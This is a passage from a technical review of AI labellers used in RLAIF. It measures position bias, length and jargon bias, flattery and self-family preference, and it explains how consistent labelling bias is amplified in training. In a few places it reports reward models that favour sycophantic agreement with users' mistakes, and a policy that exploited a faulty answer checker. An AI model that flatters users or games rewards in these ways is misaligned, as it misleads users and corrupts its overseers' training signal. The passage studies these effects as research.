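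Individual models varied far more. On summaries, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters agreed with people 27.5% of the time when the summary they preferred came first and 93.8% when it came second. The difference of about 66 points is the model's lean towards the second position, so it must have picked the second summary in both orders for at least 66% of pairs. The average of the two rates, 61%, is a fair measure of its agreement with people, and each single-order rate is more than 30 points away from it.

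The rise of 6.3 points probably understates how strongly these models favoured the second position. On harmlessness, agreement fell for five of the six models with usable results when the chosen response moved to second place, and the average fell from 67.5% to 59.0%. But the harmlessness prompt asks for the *more harmful* response, so a labeller agrees with the human label by picking the rejected response, which comes second when the chosen one comes first. These five models therefore leaned towards the second position on harmlessness too, and their results partly cancelled the others in the overall average. Reversing the sign for harmlessness gives an average lean of 10.9 points.

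He and colleagues blame the length of the prompts. The second response is closer to the closing instruction, and they think models struggle to weigh information spread over a long text. The results by task fit this explanation poorly, because the lean was 19 points for summaries and only 4 for helpfulness, although the competing summaries are usually only a sentence or two long. Prompt length also doesn't explain why the smaller Qwen2 model leaned towards the first position on all three tasks, as Google's largest model did on summaries.

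The results also complicate Google's finding about size. In all four model families that He and colleagues tested, the larger model leaned more towards one position when comparing summaries. For Qwen2, the 72-billion-parameter model leaned 27 points to the second summary and the 7-billion-parameter one leaned 9 points to the first. Agreement rates for the two orders show only the net lean, so the smaller models may still have been less consistent overall. But a developer can't assume that a large labeller has little position bias.

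### Random order

Shuffling the order of the responses corrects for position bias without extra calls. If position is unrelated to quality, the bias raises agreement on some comparisons and lowers it on others, and these effects cancel on average. Exact balance usually isn't necessary. In a sample of 200, a random shuffle might put the chosen response first in 54% of comparisons, but with the bias of the largest PaLM 2 model this would change the agreement rate by only 0.6 points. With the smallest model's bias, the change would be 2.2 points, so it makes sense to balance the orders exactly when the labeller is poor and the sample is small.

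Shuffling the order of the responses keeps errors from favouring one policy or style of answer, so a systematic error becomes random noise, but it doesn't remove the errors. Position still determines 18% of the largest model's labels, and about half of these go to the wrong response.

A reward model can cope with random noise, at a price. If position decides a share $d$ of the labels at random, a response that would otherwise win with probability $p$ now wins with probability

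$$p' = (1-d)\,p + \frac{d}{2}.$$

With $d = 0.18$ and $p = 0.90$, this gives 0.83. The better response still wins most of the time, but the score gap that the reward model learns shrinks from 2.20 to 1.57. The reward model also needs about $1/(1-d)^2$ times as many comparisons to tell two nearly equal kinds of response apart with the same certainty. This is 1.5 times as many for the largest PaLM 2 model and five times as many for the smallest.

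These multiples assume that position is equally likely to decide any comparison, but in practice it mostly decides close ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the responses, and not on their difference in length. The formula therefore overstates the loss for clear comparisons and understates it for close ones.

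One of Google's results is weak evidence that reward models average out this kind of noise. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on 62.7% of summary comparisons, but a reward model trained on its labels reached 66.4% on held-out human labels. The evidence is weak because the two figures come from different samples and Google had already averaged the labels over both orders.

### Averaging both orders

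Labelling each pair in both orders takes twice as many model calls but at least partly corrects the individual labels. Suppose a labeller gives response A a 0.9 probability of being preferred when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Lee and colleagues used the plain average, which here is 0.65.

The alternative is to average the log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the result back to a probability. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a reason for doing this. In their model, position adds a fixed amount $b$ to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. Write $q$ for the labeller's preference for A without any position effect. Then

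$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = q + b, \qquad \ell_{\text{A second}} = q - b,$$

and the two equations have one solution:

$$q = \frac{\ell_{\text{A first}} + \ell_{\text{A second}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{\text{A first}} - \ell_{\text{A second}}}{2}.$$

In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Half their sum is 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 for A. Half their difference is 1.30, so this labeller would choose the first of two equally good responses 79% of the time. If the developer had tested only one order, they would know $q + b$ but not how much of it came from position.

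The soft label is 0.65 by the plain average and 0.71 by the other method. Both favour A, but they train the reward model towards gaps of 0.62 and 0.90 respectively. The plain average produces the smaller gap because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so position bias could raise A's probability only slightly above 0.9 but could lower it by much more.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out how large this loss is in general. OSCAR is a statistical model for combining the verdicts of several AI judges. It extends the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity for each judge, meaning how strongly the judge reacts to a difference in quality, and with terms for position, length and whether a response comes from the judge's own model family. Let $D$ be the judge's net preference for the first position when two responses are equally good, which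 is the chance of choosing the first minus the chance of choosing the second. Averaging the probabilities over both orders removes the lean, but for responses of similar quality it also multiplies the judge's apparent sensitivity by about

$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2).$$

The labeller in the example has $D = 0.57$, so the formula predicts an averaged gap 67% as large as the true one. The actual ratio is 0.62 to 0.90, or 69%. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$ and keeps 36% of its sensitivity.

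The prediction held up well on real judgements. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect on 594 prompts, then measured its sensitivity on 198 others with and without a correction for position. Across the 15 of 18 judges with a usable ratio, the observed loss closely followed $1 - D^2$, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two. Averaging both orders left Llama-4-Scout with only 54% of its sensitivity and the small model gemma-3n-E4B with 71%.

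This loss is often harmless for training. If one labeller supplies every label, smaller reward gaps act much like a stronger penalty for drift, and the developer can adjust the penalty. The loss matters more when several labellers contribute to one dataset, because those with a strong position bias will seem to have weaker preferences than they do. The loss also varies between comparisons, since the formula applies to close ones and clear ones lose proportionally less.

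Averaging log-odds has its own weakness, because extreme probabilities dominate the result. If a labeller gives A 0.99 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, the log-odds average is equivalent to a probability of 0.70. If the first figure is 0.999, the result is 0.88. The plain average is 0.52 in both cases. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 means very little when a labeller has just written an explanation ending in its choice, so a developer who averages log-odds after chain of thought should clamp the probabilities first. Labellers are also often overconfident, as the calibration tests described earlier found, so it may even help that a plain average pulls their estimates closer to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues' method is better if the probabilities are trustworthy, but the plain average is safer if nobody has checked them.

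Neither calculation helps much when the labeller gives only written verdicts. Two verdicts per pair produce a label of 1, 0 or 0.5, and the size of $b$ can't be estimated from a single pair. Estimating it takes many pairs, as in the model of Zhang and colleagues. They tested the model on 1,000 simulated comparisons, where they knew each judge's true bias. The estimate separated a biased judge from an unbiased one when the model had verdicts in both orders, but it stayed wrong with only one order because the model counted part of the position effect as a difference in quality.

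### Keeping only consistent pairs

A developer can also have the model label each pair in both orders and discard the pairs whose two labels conflict. This would keep 82% of the summary comparisons with the largest PaLM 2 model, 79% with the middle one and 44% with the smallest.

Discarding the inconsistent pairs raises agreement with people, even though the labeller is no better. If the discarded pairs had matched the human labels half the time, as they would when position bias is shuffled, Google's agreement rates imply that the largest model matched people on 84% of its consistent pairs, the middle one on 80% and the smallest on 79%. The smallest model looks almost as good as the middle one because more than half of its pairs were discarded. Anyone who reports an agreement rate after filtering should therefore also report how many pairs were kept.

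Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts mostly removes close ones. In the model with a fixed position effect, a verdict stays the same after the swap only if the preference $q$ is larger than $b$ in either direction. The labeller in the worked example has $b = 1.30$, so its verdicts are consistent only when its underlying preference for one response is above 79%. The worked pair, at 71%, would be discarded even though the labeller did prefer A.

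Discarding pairs whose label changes when the order is swapped removes a lot of noise, because labels on close pairs are the least reliable. But responses become more alike as a policy improves, so a reward model trained only on clear differences will later have to score close pairs unlike those in its training data. A less drastic option is to keep the conflicting pairs with a soft label near 0.5. This trains the reward model to rate the two responses about equally, which is usually closer to the truth than a confident label in either direction.

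Bao and colleagues show how much data a filter can cost. They applied their voting rule, which requires a margin of two votes, to about 45,000 helpfulness prompts. With four votes, two in each order, a labeller that always chose the first position would split two to two and lose every pair. The results on helpfulness were:

| Labeller | Pairs kept with 4 votes | Pairs kept with 6 votes | Pairs kept with 8 votes | Reward model accuracy with 6 votes |
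|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 16,242 | 17,399 | 17,531 | 67.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 17,992 | 19,141 | 19,259 | 75.9% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 27,371 | 30,265 | 30,358 | 81.1% |

Even the largest labeller lost about a third of the pairs, and the smallest lost more than 60%, partly because some of its verdicts were unreadable. Votes beyond the sixth added almost no data and no accuracy. Going from four votes to six kept more pairs partly because a margin of two requires a 75% majority among four votes but only 67% among six.

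The smaller dataset was still worth having. In a separate test, apparently with the 13-billion-parameter labeller, dropping the voting step lowered the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness from 80.0% to 64.8%. A drop this large suggests that noise from position bias can do serious harm when the labeller is weak. The test removed the repeated votes and the filter together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

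It is hard to tell from forced choices whether a close pair is a tie or a weak preference. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a judge must always name a winner, we can't infer from its choices how often the two responses are equivalent, because many different rates of ties would produce the same choices. If the labeller may answer "tie", its answers provide this information directly, and the developer can discard or soften the tied pairs without also losing the weak preferences.

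### Scoring each response separately

A labeller that scores each response in a separate prompt can't favour one position over another. In a study of ten models, He and colleagues compared separate scores from 1 to 10 with pairwise choices averaged over both orders. The separate scores matched human judgments at least slightly more often for every model and task with usable results. On summaries, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters reached 79.3% agreement using separate scores and 72.8% using pairwise choices.

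GPT-4's agreement on harmlessness rose from 55.6% to 79.1%. Position bias cannot explain all of this gain, which is far larger than expected given that the pairwise rate already averages both orders. The pairwise prompt's reversed question may have caused some of the difference. The comparison also depends on how the researchers count ties, where both responses get the same score, which are common on short scales.

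### Position bias in newer models

Position bias has persisted through several generations of models. Wedgwood and colleagues put the responses in random order in their agreement tests of models from late 2025. People chose the second response almost exactly half the time, but GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. With 27,734 comparisons, the standard error is 0.3 points, so chance can't explain any of the three models' results.

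These percentages measure something different from Google's 18%. A labeller that chooses the second position 61.2% of the time chooses it 22.4 percentage points more often than the first, so a swap test would find that it picked the second position both times in at least 22.4% of pairs. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more biased than the largest PaLM 2 model. The second option was always labelled B in this experiment, so some of the effect could be a preference for the letter B.

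Liu and colleagues report a far more extreme case. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight reasoning model, the same responses in both orders, and it chose the first one in more than 99% of its judgements. The table shows each model's position bias on the same scale.

| Labeller | Comparisons | Lean, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, largest | Summaries | 16 to the first |
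| PaLM 2, smallest | Summaries | 55 to the second |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Helpfulness | 28 to the first |
| Qwen2, 72 billion | Summaries | 27 to the second |
| GPT-5.1 | Opinions, advice, creative writing | 6 to the second |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Opinions, advice, creative writing | 4 to the second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Opinions, advice, creative writing | 22 to the second |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Mixed judgements of model responses | At least 98 to the first |

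The tasks and prompts differ, and a dataset whose pairs are closer in quality will show a larger position bias, so small differences in the table mean little. The direction of the bias clearly varies from model to model, so no single correction works for all of them. A developer has to measure each labeller's bias with the prompt that will be used for labelling.

A strong position bias can also make a judge seem insensitive to quality. Adding a position term raised OSCAR's sensitivity estimate for Llama-4-Scout from 0.36 to 0.67. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations for comparing chatbots, adding the term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 to first place, which matched human votes. Across four datasets, the correction reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. But no statistical model can recover a preference that never affects the verdict. After the correction,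 the DeepSeek model's estimated sensitivity was zero on the held-out prompts.

### When balancing the order improves agreement with people

Removing position bias makes labels fairer, but it doesn't always bring them closer to human judgements. The clearest evidence comes from rubrics rather than pairs of responses. Xu and colleagues had six open-weight models score single responses from 1 to 5 and changed the order in which the rubric listed the five scores. In the balanced version, each score appeared equally often in each position over ten readings, so the models would choose each position 20% of the time if position had no effect.

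Scoring each response separately removes the bias caused by the order of two responses, but it can introduce a bias towards certain positions in the list of options the model chooses from. Most of the models tested did not choose evenly across positions. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

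Two of the datasets had human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared the average of ten balanced readings with the average of ten readings in the usual fixed order, so neither had the advantage of averaging over more readings. Balancing significantly improved the correlation with human ratings in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset and never significantly reduced it. The largest gains, of 0.07 to 0.08, were for GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B, which were among the more biased models. Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing improves agreement with people only when the judge is strongly biased.

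Shuffling mainly helps models with a strong position bias, with exceptions. Gemma-3-12B had a strong bias on a set of stories but gained nothing there, and the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B made a small but significant gain on the news summaries.

Pairwise labels should behave similarly, because averaging two orders can change the verdict only where the order mattered. If the averaged probabilities pick the human-preferred response in 65% of those pairs, compared with 50% under a random order, agreement would rise by 2.7 points for the largest PaLM 2 model and by 8.4 for the smallest. For a labeller that is rarely affected by order, a second call on every pair adds very little agreement, and the money might be better spent on more comparisons.

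In the rubric experiment, random orders worked about as well as exactly balanced orders, with no significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations. Three balanced orders captured 70% of the improvement, and five captured 87%. Reading the rubric ten times in the same order captured only 8%, because every reading had the same position bias.

Changing the prompt was less effective. Telling the model to ignore the order of the options did not change the bias, and asking it to check each option step by step reduced the bias by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

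Average agreement can also hide changes that matter for training. Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt by their scores, once with the fixed order and once with the balanced orders. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall order bias, changed its top response on 21% to 38% of prompts. Its order effects cancelled out across the dataset but not within each prompt, so they would still affect a developer who trains on the highest-scoring response.

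## Feature tests: what AI labellers reward that people do not

A labeller that always prefers the longer response will pass a swap test, because swapping two responses changes their positions but not their lengths. A labeller that favours bullet points, flattery or its own style of writing will pass for the same reason. Researchers have two ways of finding these biases.

In a counterfactual test, researchers change one feature of a response, hold the rest fixed, and see which version the labeller prefers. If the change affects only that feature, it must have caused the preference. But researchers can test only the features they think of, and it is hard to change one without changing others. For example, making an answer longer usually adds either information or padding.

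The alternative is to collect a large set of ordinary judgments and search for features that predict the choice. This can reveal unsuspected preferences without altering the text, but it finds only correlations. If the longer answers in a dataset also tend to be more polite, researchers may mistake an effect of length for an effect of politeness.

### Five features changed one at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports counterfactual tests of length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 queries for each. Most queries came from real users, but for flattery the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

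GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The test compared only the two rewrites, because rewriting always introduces small, unrequested changes and this way both versions contain them.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs for each feature, so the percentages have standard errors of about five points. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about language-processing research and needed expertise.

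Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data called Skywork, chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people favoured it just as much. They chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did.

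The prompted labellers (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) showed a different pattern, diverging most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who checked only reward models trained on existing data would have missed this preference for flattery, and could then have introduced it by using one of the three prompted models as a labeller.

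The reward models chose flattering answers almost as often as people did, but often in different pairs. Their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges who each chose by coin flip would differ on 50%.

In the length test, GPT-4o had instructions to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is close to a request for padding. People's dislike of the longer versions therefore doesn't show that they dislike thorough answers.

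### Tracing the biases to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers describe these as human preferences, although language models helped to produce part of Skywork.

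The training data favours jargon only slightly, but people rejected it in four out of five test pairs, where little else differed. In ordinary data, jargon probably comes with expertise, and a reward model can't easily separate their effects on the label. Across all five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices on the test pairs and −0.12 with people's.

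This evidence is still correlational. Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained the reward models with 500 to 1,000 extra examples per feature. In each example, the rejected response was one that GPT-4o had rewritten to contain the feature. The retrained models chose the vague version 30 points less often, the jargon 26 points less often and the longer version 15 points less often, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Since a modest amount of data can change these preferences so much, it is plausible that data created them. Disagreement with people clearly fell only for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for structure and flattery, because the models had not favoured either too much before retraining and the new data overcorrected them.

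### Searching 27,000 judgments for concepts

Wedgwood and colleagues applied the search approach to the same 27,734 comparisons on which they measured agreement. They turned each response into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features, to represent each difference with about four of 32 features.

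These features come without names, so GPT-5.1 read the five comparisons in which each feature was strongest and proposed a description. GPT-5-mini tested each description on 100 other comparisons, and 18 of the 32 passed. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, for people and for each model, controlling for length.

All three models favoured responses that stressed concrete structures and measurable steps over ones that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. People were also at least seven points more favourable than the models to responses that focused on personal growth and resilience rather than emotions and empathy. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about six points less favourable than people to responses that complied with harmful requests. Claude was the only judge, human or model, that marked down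 responses for taking a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of an AI.

Developers may want some of these differences. For example, a labeller that is stricter than the public about harmful requests isn't necessarily making a mistake.

On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1's preference for answers about facts and formal procedures over answers about self-help, such as surveillance equipment or lawsuits, was about 16 points higher than users'. This result is tentative because the Reddit labels may be reversed.

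The features explain only part of the models' behaviour. They predicted the models' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained directly on those choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but few of its internal features had a description that passed the test. Much of what drives an AI labeller's choices is evidently present in the text but has not yet been described.

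### A preference for related models' text

In the same data, GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for refusing harmful requests was active. A shared policy on refusals may therefore explain part of the preference.

Answer quality is the main obstacle to measuring a judge's bias toward its own model family, because a judge may often pick its family's answers simply because they are good. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers, so any answer from a judge's own family came from another model in that family.

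The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure Qwen was heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi wasn't biased at all. But Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with quality. Awuni and colleagues instead fixed the family that wrote the answers and varied the judge. If $P(j,f)$ is the support that judge $j$ gives to family $f$, with a tie counted as half, the bias is

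$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f).$$

All four families then showed a preference for their own:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points (before rounding) |

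Controlling for human judgments of the same pairs didn't shrink the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Familiarity seems to account for much of this preference. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, token for token, and adding predictability to the statistical model cut the preference by 61%. The figures may be too low, because in 55% of pairs the winner changed when the two texts swapped order, and these pairs counted as ties.

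Other results also suggest that most of the bias comes from the writing itself. In a test on medical answers, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style from the comparison by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. With the authors hidden, the models no longer preferred their own selections. When the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose whether or not the label was true.

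Familiarity may not fully explain why judges favour their own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges on a coding benchmark still did so when the researchers compared only highly predictable texts. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, reports no significant family preference for any of three model families after subtracting human scores and the other judges' opinions.

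### When the labeller and the policy share an origin

In ordinary RLAIF both responses come from the policy, so a fixed bonus for the labeller's own family would apply to both and cancel out. A bias towards familiar text can still favour one response over the other. If the labeller and the policy are the same model or closely related, the response that is more predictable to the labeller is usually the one the policy was already more likely to write. Training on such labels strengthens the policy's existing tendencies and leaves in place any mistakes the two models share.

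The family bonus does matter when a dataset mixes responses from several models, because the labels favour models that resemble the labeller. It also matters at evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes tests where one model generated training data for a smaller model, which a judge model then evaluated. The judges' bias towards the smaller model averaged 23.6% when the generator and the judge were the same model, 8.9% when they belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family. The generators in these tests wrote training text, not preference labels, but a developer who uses one model both to label the data and to judge the trained policy runs a similar risk.

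### Why more comparisons can't separate quality from presentation

An obvious remedy for a length bias is to estimate its size from the labels and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone don't contain the necessary information. Their model adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

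Here $\theta$ is a response's quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, $c$ is the weight the judge gives that feature, and $\kappa$ is the judge's position bias. Adding $\delta x$ to every response's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one with log-odds of 1.2. The long answer may be better by 1.2, with length having no effect on the judge's choice, or it may be better by 0.2 and receive a bonus of 1.0 for being long. Both explanations fit every comparison equally well. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same pair can be shown in both orders, whereas an answer has only one length.

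In 48 sets of real judgments, Xu and colleagues found that the data favoured no value of $c$ over any other, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. Software that "debiases" the scores can still return a number, but only by assuming that length is unrelated to quality. That assumption is sometimes badly wrong. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length reduced the share of the top summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

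The same difficulty arises with self-preference. Liu and colleagues' OSCAR model has a term for each judge's own family. They describe a case with two families in which a change in the quality scores exactly offsets a change in the family effects.

To avoid harmful corrections, Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected judgments agree with a small set of trusted labels at least as well as the raw judgments do. With ten or more trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, though a sample that small can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. The rule was also cautious. When length was irrelevant to quality, it applied the correction in only 34% of cases with ten labels and 59% with 40.

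The other option is to write the same content in a short and a long version, much as in a counterfactual test. Quality then cancels within each pair, so the judge's choice measures $c$ directly. This still assumes that the extra words are worth nothing to a reader, which only people can confirm.

### Fifteen judges and a taste for elaboration

Xu and colleagues also tested fifteen models on answers whose quality they controlled. Each set held 30 answers built from true and false statements, and five of the answers were entirely true. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. The task was to find the five true ones, and these are seven of the results:

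| Judge | Sets tested | Taste for elaboration ($c$) | Top five found | Found after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | 1.32 | 60% | 87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

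The bias was strong in the cheap models, but in the frontier models it was absent or too weak to affect the result. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap model that slightly preferred brevity, did worse after the correction.

The values of $c$ are useful for comparing judges, but not as literal predictions of their choices. GPT-4o-mini's value of 0.98 implies that it would pick the elaborated answer in 73% of pairs of equal quality, but in a direct test it did so every time. It also marked down obvious filler, so it rewarded the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

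Frontier models may be more easily swayed by decoration on other tasks. When a strong model can spot a false statement, decoration hardly affects its choice, but it can't check opinions and advice in the same way. GPT-5.1 was almost neutral here, yet it preferred long, formal answers when judging responses to Reddit questions about academia. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified all five true answers in the one set it judged, but it was one of the three prompted labellers whose average preference for length in open-ended answers differed greatly from people's. A developer using a frontier labeller for subjective comparisons still has reason to test it.

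### People have these biases too

Human raters are also swayed by presentation. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogues, people had a length bias of 12.9%, against 17.3% for the AI judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both people and models. People in the counterfactual study favoured structured answers as much as the reward models did.

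Flattery is the most worrying case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, gave public reward models 64 responses that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They attribute such biases to the preference data, and cite earlier evidence that raters favour responses that match a user's beliefs even after allowing for truthfulness. They suspect the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as in HH-RLHF, because that person may believe the mistake.

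Replacing human raters with an AI exchanges one set of biases for another, and the AI's are often larger. In a small check reported in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people preferred the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of five AI judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. With 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by 13 points, but that is smaller than any of those four gaps.

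How much to correct these biases depends on the goal. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues for measuring an AI labeller's biases relative to human preferences if the goal is to match people. By that standard, a labeller that favours lists as much as people do needs no correction. If the goal is accurate answers, favouring responses that agree with the user is a fault even when every rater does it.

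### Why a consistent bias does more harm than random error

Suppose careful raters prefer the shorter response in 60% of the pairs where length differs, and two labellers each get 15% of these pairs wrong. The first makes its errors at random, so some cancel out and the shorter response wins 57% of the time. The second errs only by picking the longer response when the shorter one is better, so the shorter response wins 45% of the time. Although both labellers are 85% accurate, a reward model trained on the first's labels will have a weakened preference for brevity, while one trained on the second's will prefer length, and collecting more labels from the second labeller makes this outcome more certain.

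Reinforcement learning then magnifies the difference. Under the penalised objective, a reward advantage of $b$ multiplies the odds of a feature by $e^{b/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy starts with equal numbers of long and short responses, alike in every other respect that the reward model scores. At the optimum, 2% of its responses would be long with correct labels, 6% with the random labeller's and 88% with the biased labeller's. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction.

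Shapira and colleagues proved more generally that optimisation increases a behaviour when it is over-represented among the starting policy's high-reward responses. They tested the prediction by sampling several responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, flattery rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others.

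In several experiments, training tolerated a large share of random errors. Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with noise that changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, and the gains from more data still followed roughly the same curve. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 80% on RewardBench when a quarter of their training labels were randomised and 76% when half were. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems did nearly as well with up to 30% of rewards wrong as with none wrong.

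Patterned errors do more damage than random ones. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compares the two at the same rate in a classification task. Mislabelling 3.5% of the examples at random lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while swapping easily confused categories at that rate lowered it by 1.3. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with a faulty answer checker. When the checker accepted every wrong answer that contained the trigger word "python", training collapsed. When it accepted them only half the time, the policy never learned to exploit the fault and training was nearly normal. This change also halved the number of errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency, but neither experiment suggests that the error rate alone determines the damage.

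Random labelling errors can also make a reward model's scores depend more on length. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF data with randomly chosen labels reversed. With 30% reversed, the smaller model still ranked over 61% of test pairs correctly, but the correlation between its scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When noise obscures the subtler signs of quality, a reward model seems to rely more on features that are easy to learn. Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the same number on the clearest pairs left it largely intact. AI labellers also tend to make their errors on close pairs.

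Using many human raters helps only with biases they don't share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, though nobody has yet measured this effect. When a single AI labels the whole dataset, all of its biases are present throughout.

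## Training experiments: models trained on AI labels and on human labels

Developers want to know how well a model trained on a set of labels will perform, which an agreement rate does not directly measure. The main evidence is still Google's comparison of human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues cite it in their 2026 survey for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF.

### Google's comparison

Lee and colleagues trained the smallest PaLM 2 model using labels from the largest. For summaries, they first fine-tuned the small model on Reddit posts and their summaries. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they started from a version that could already follow instructions. Both starting models also served as baselines.

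For each task, the researchers fitted two reward models to the same comparisons, one using the original human labels and the other using AI labels. The labels differed in form as well as source, because the AI labels were soft and the human labels were hard. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy for eight passes through the prompts, with a penalty weight of 0.05.

Reinforcement learning produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, from which researchers must choose one. Lee and colleagues took four with high rewards, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. An AI judge therefore helped choose even the policy trained on human labels, which may have made it more similar to the policy trained on AI labels.

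People judged the final policies on about 2,000 items, with three raters for each. They ranked summaries and helpful responses without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each response as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe and hard to rank.

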